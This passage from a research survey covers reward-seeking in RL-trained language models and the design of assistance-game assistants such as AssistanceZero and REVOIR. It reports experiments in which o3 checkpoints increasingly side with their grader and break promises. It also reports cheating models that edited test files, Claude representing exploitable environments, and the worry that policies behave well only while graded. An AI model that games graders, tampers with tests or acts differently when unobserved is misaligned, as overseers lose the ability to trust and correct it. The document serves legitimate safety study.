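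Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, such as reward-seeking. The prediction gives only the direction of this effect, so measuring its size in a particular model requires an experiment.

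### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran such an experiment on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. When the grader and the developers want the same thing, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two apart:

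1. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and memos, from an imaginary world where the grader prefers one of two equally good coding styles. A matching set described another authority that prefers the opposite style. This authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
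3. They gave both copies coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had nothing to imitate. The second authority was included because, in earlier trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a style, concluded that the leadership must favor it too, and adopted it. Having the two authorities disagree rules out this explanation.

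Let $p$ be how often a copy uses a style when it believes that the grader prefers that style and the other authority prefers the opposite. Let $q$ be how often the other copy, which believes the reverse, uses the same style. The researchers measure the gap as a difference in log odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

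Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a single training run of o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew from the first checkpoint to the last. The gaps between pairs of those other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. Among the four main sets of tasks, the increase was clear in two, and the results were mixed in the other two.

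They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it cannot finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

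In log odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time, so its behavior changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

Models that had learned to cheat were also more reward-seeking. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the files that tested their code. For one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned test files, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

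### How strong is the evidence?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader.

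The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents described an automated code grader, so it is unclear whether policies trained on reward models for conversation develop the same tendency. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways, although a bias in the documents would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

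*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Its training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could also mean the method was poorly tuned for it.

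Anthropic has related evidence from a different method. Højmark and colleagues cite its report that, as training went on, Claude Fable 5 increasingly represented internally whether it could exploit its environment for reward. Anthropic's researchers also found that suppressing the model's representation of a grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward.

All of this is consistent with Turner's claim that reward need not become a policy's goal, but it makes it unsafe to assume that reward won't become the goal. The motive could also be something close to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI might want each of its actions reinforced, or might want people to deploy it regardless of its reward. The o3 experiment does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified.

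Better graders may not stop a policy from learning to act on its predictions of what the grader will reward. Developers usually correct a policy that has learned the wrong goal by adding training situations where that goal earns less reward. But a policy that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward in those situations too. It may then behave well until it predicts that its actions won't be graded.

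### What developers can do with a separate reward model

Leike, Krueger and colleagues separated the reward model from the policy partly so that developers could see what they were training an agent to pursue. With the chatbot, developers could take 1,000 harmful answers, replace every space with a cat emoji, and score both versions. The emoji versions would score 2 and the originals 0, exposing the flaw before any policy had trained against the reward model. But someone would have to think of trying emojis. Developers can find flaws that nobody thought to test for by running an automated search, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso did, or by reading a judge's reasons, as Lai, Huang and colleagues did.

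Combining the policy and the reward model makes inspecting the reward model less useful. With Direct Preference Optimization, developers can compute the implicit reward of any answer, but by then the policy has already changed to match it. If one model both acts and judges, training it to act can change its judgments, as happened in Zhou's experiment. A reward model that keeps learning needs a new inspection after every update. A frozen reward model is easiest to inspect, but any mistakes the inspection misses will remain.

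Developers can also reuse a separate reward model, for example to train another policy or to choose among finished answers. Reuse has limits, though, and Razin, Wang and colleagues proved that a reward model can work well for training one policy and poorly for training another. Developers can also keep a second reward model out of training and use it to check the policy, though it may still share the first one's mistakes.

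Inspecting the reward model shows what training favors, but not what goals the policy has learned. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model for testing methods of uncovering hidden goals. It exploits known biases of reward models and conceals this, replicating a model that four teams of people had investigated in an earlier exercise. When the reward model is separate, investigators can use a list of its biases to decide what to look for in the policy.

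The policy may in turn help developers find flaws in the grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring reward-seeking throughout training. If a model's behavior suddenly shifts further toward what its grader rewards and away from what its developers want, the grader may have begun to reward something the model identifies as unintended. Nobody has yet shown that this warning would come early enough to be useful.

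## Can trained systems keep the guarantees of assistance games?

Training can produce assistants that wait for evidence about what people want, learn from corrections and ask useful questions, as the theory of assistance games predicts. The clearest success is an assistant that helps with building in the video game Minecraft. But the theory's guarantees apply to an agent that keeps a belief about the human's goal and acts on it, and experiments have not shown that trained networks do this internally. Most language models trained to ask questions have no explicit belief about the user's goal.

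### Two obstacles to scaling

Assistance games are hard to solve because, before each action, the assistant has to consider what the person might do next, what that would reveal about the goal, and what it should do then. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work had handled fewer than 20 possible goals.

The assistant also needs a model of the human to interpret what she does and predict how she will respond. RLHF does not need this model because it relies only on people's judgments of answers.

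### A building assistant in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues developed the AssistanceZero method to deal with both obstacles. In their task, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, counting air. The person and the assistant both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses.

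Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant using PPO and a simulated human, but it contributed nothing to building the house. The shared reward was a noisy signal because it also depended on the human's actions, and even a sensible guess about the house was often wrong. Early in training, the assistant mostly lost points for touching blocks, so it learned to leave them alone. Rewarding it only for its own actions and adding a bonus for correct blocks raised its share of the house to 7%. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might stop the human from acting in order to do the work itself.

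AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network with memory reads the history of both players' actions and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of future reward;
- a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the human might take next.

The third output is an explicit belief about the goal. It replaces a list of $10^{400}$ houses with 1,100 short lists of probabilities, one for each position.

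The assistant then plans with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which the program AlphaZero used to master chess and Go. Each simulated line of play has four steps:

1. The search picks a promising assistant action and draws a human action from the network's predictions.
2. It adds both actions to the history $h$, which gives a longer history $h'$, and runs the network again to get an updated belief.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

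$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\;\hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

4. It continues until it reaches a history it has not tried before, then uses the network's estimate of future reward from there.

After many simulations, the assistant favors the actions that the search tried most often. Because the belief changes within each simulation, the search can put a value on waiting. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a position needs a stone block and a 30% chance that it should stay empty. Placing the block now is worth 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while waiting is worth 0.7 if the human's next move will show whether the block belongs there.

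Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated human on 1,000 episodes, using houses that were not in the training data:

| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Human's building actions | Share of house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 71% |
| Standard PPO | 0% | 203 | 72% |
| Best version of PPO | 7% | 191 | 74% |
| AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 | 80% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 27% | 158 | 80% |

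The last row shows that by the end of training, the network could choose equally good actions without the search, so the improvement did not come from extra computation during the test.

### Simulated and real people

An assistant trained with an unrealistic human model may not help real people. Researchers compared eight human models with recordings of five people building houses. Models trained only to maximize reward predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The best imitation model had finished 41% of a house after ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. Combining imitation with tree search raised this to 75% and made predictions only slightly worse, so they used a combined model for their remaining experiments.

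With that model, they compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict what a human builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. The other also learned from recordings of an expert assistant, as in the first stage of RLHF. These two assistants built 2% and 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26% and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. The researchers did not test full RLHF, because it is hard to judge an action such as a step to the left in isolation.

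Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with the better imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too tall, and after the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

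The study measured helpfulness, so it does not show whether the assistant would accept being switched off. Training also used the exact plan of every house to calculate the true reward, which developers can rarely do, so AssistanceZero was never trained on a faulty proxy.

### What learning algorithms can guarantee

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it will find a good policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such a result for a simpler game with $T$ rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward $r$. Their measure of failure is

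$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}\big)$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and the second is what the players actually earned. For $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, the algorithms keep the gap from growing faster than $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, or $\sqrt{T}$ if the players agree on a code beforehand. Over many rounds, the players therefore earn at least about 63% of the best fixed pair's total. To make the average gap per round ten times smaller, they need 10,000 times as many rounds without a code and 100 times as many with one.

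The 63% comes from the problem of covering as many items as possible with a limited number of sets. Suppose a user has two buttons, and the assistant can attach one response to each. Each response satisfies some of the user's possible preferences, and the assistant has to choose the two that together satisfy the most. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are hard.

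The guarantee also fails if preferences can react to what the players do. Suppose the user wants tea, coffee or juice but still has only two buttons. An adversary who watches the players' past behavior can keep choosing drinks so that the players are right at most half the time. The best fixed pair of policies would have been right at least two thirds of the time, so the players fall behind that pair by at least one sixth of a point per round, however long they play. This worst case matters for assistants that might change what their users want.

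This game differs from the original assistance game, in which the human has one fixed preference and early actions affect later ones. Here each round stands alone, the preference can change between rounds, and the assistant sees the reward after every response. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under one fixed preference as an open problem. Their result also requires the human to follow a particular learning algorithm, which real users would not do.

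Their assistant runs a separate trial-and-error learner for each human action, and each learner tracks which responses have earned the most reward. The assistant keeps no belief about the human's preference, so an assistant can do provably well in this game without reasoning about what the human wants.

### Teaching language models to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how assistance games could replace RLHF for language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and a written task description would be the hidden goal. One language model would simulate the user, and another, with access to the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that tricked the simulated user would still get a low score if the judge detected the deception. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests, which would give the assistant an incentive to look for bugs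 that the user had missed.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022), in *Assistance with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of answering clear questions directly and asking for clarification of vague ones. The resulting model answered more accurately than a version that could not ask. It learned by imitation and had no explicit belief about what the user meant.

Later systems learned from rewards instead. *CollabLLM* (2025) trains a model on the estimated long-term value of each reply in a simulated conversation. In a study with 201 people, this raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) reports a score of 0.65 on writing tasks after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.50 for the original model and 0.46 after imitation. *SpeakRL* (2025) has the model write out its doubts separately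 from its questions. None of these systems keeps a list of possible goals with probabilities. Some also keep the reward model separate from the policy, as *Asking What Matters* (2026) does when scoring questions about software tasks.

Simulated users are a weak point in this kind of training. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistant models asked to play users are too cooperative and well organized. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an assistant learned to exploit this by asking whether the user had anything else to add, which made the simulated user reveal the next part of its hidden goal. The researchers then trained with a stricter simulated user.

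Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant. Their design is close to the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, since the judges are given the user's intent and the assistant is not. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in the simulated user, then tested them with 283 people. The copy trained with a model prompted to play a user won 51% of comparisons against the original assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. The assistant had no explicit belief about the user's intent, and its reward was still a proxy, the average score from two language models.

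### Adding an explicit belief

Another approach is to build the belief about what the user wants into the program around a language model. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that does this without any training. A language model proposes several descriptions of what the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The system then simulates how the user would answer possible questions, estimates how much better it could act after each answer, and asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's time.

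Suppose a user asks for an omelet, the assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that she avoids dairy, and a suitable omelet is worth 1. Using milk without asking is worth 0.6 on average. If having to answer a question reduces the value by 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9. But if she can correct a mistake before it does any harm, and having to correct it also reduces the value by 0.1, acting first is worth 1 - 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in a question-answering task, REVOIR did ask less often.

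On simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when researchers increased their reasoning effort, so more reasoning did not make them more careful about what the user wanted. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and its users were simulated. It also cannot consider a goal that the language model fails to propose, which is a version of the earlier problem where the AI's starting beliefs leave out the truth.

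Researchers have built similar systems for robots. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that infers a cook's goal from words and actions, and interrupts with a question only when it expects to learn enough from the answer. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, compares the predictions with what the person did, and passes the resulting probabilities to a planner.

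### Does the trained network reason about goals at all?

Rohin Shah, who led the work behind the earlier kitchen examples, considers assistance games a good framework but doubts that they will work for AI built by scaling up deep learning. Training searches for a program that performs well, and the intelligence is in that program rather than in the search. For the safety argument to apply, the program itself must be uncertain about what people want and learn from watching them. But training constrains only how the program behaves on the training inputs, and a program that does not reason about uncertain goals at all can behave the same way on those inputs. Shah would be more optimistic if advanced AI came from explicit planning or search.

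For example, one booking assistant might keep probabilities for what each user wants, while another has learned to ask for the date whenever a request omits it. The two would behave identically in training if missing dates were the only source of doubt there. But if a user with a complete request tried to stop the booking, only the first assistant would have a reason to treat that as evidence about what the user wants. The assistant that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues trained by trial and error supports part of Shah's point, since it earns a high reward with no belief about goals.

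Developers could keep the system's belief about the user's goals and its decision rule in ordinary code, as REVOIR does. They can then read the list of possible goals and check why the system acted. But learned models still propose the goals, predict the user's behavior and score the results, so an error in any of them can make the decision rule pick the wrong action. Developers may also be tempted to remove the explicit planning if the system works as well without it, as AssistanceZero did.

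More varied training would make simple habits less successful. With $10^{400}$ possible houses, an assistant cannot memorize the right response to each one. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory, the assistant's contribution fell from 25% of the house to slightly below zero, so it had been relying on what it had seen the human do. This is consistent with the assistant tracking the human's goal, but it could also have learned many separate rules for reading the human's actions.

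A more direct test would vary how sure the system is and how reliable the person is. In the earlier off-switch example, an agent that is 60% sure its action is good should defer to a person who is right 80% of the time, but an agent that is 95% sure should not. A network that had merely learned to defer would defer in both cases and fail the test, although people might be safer with it whenever the agent's confidence was misplaced.
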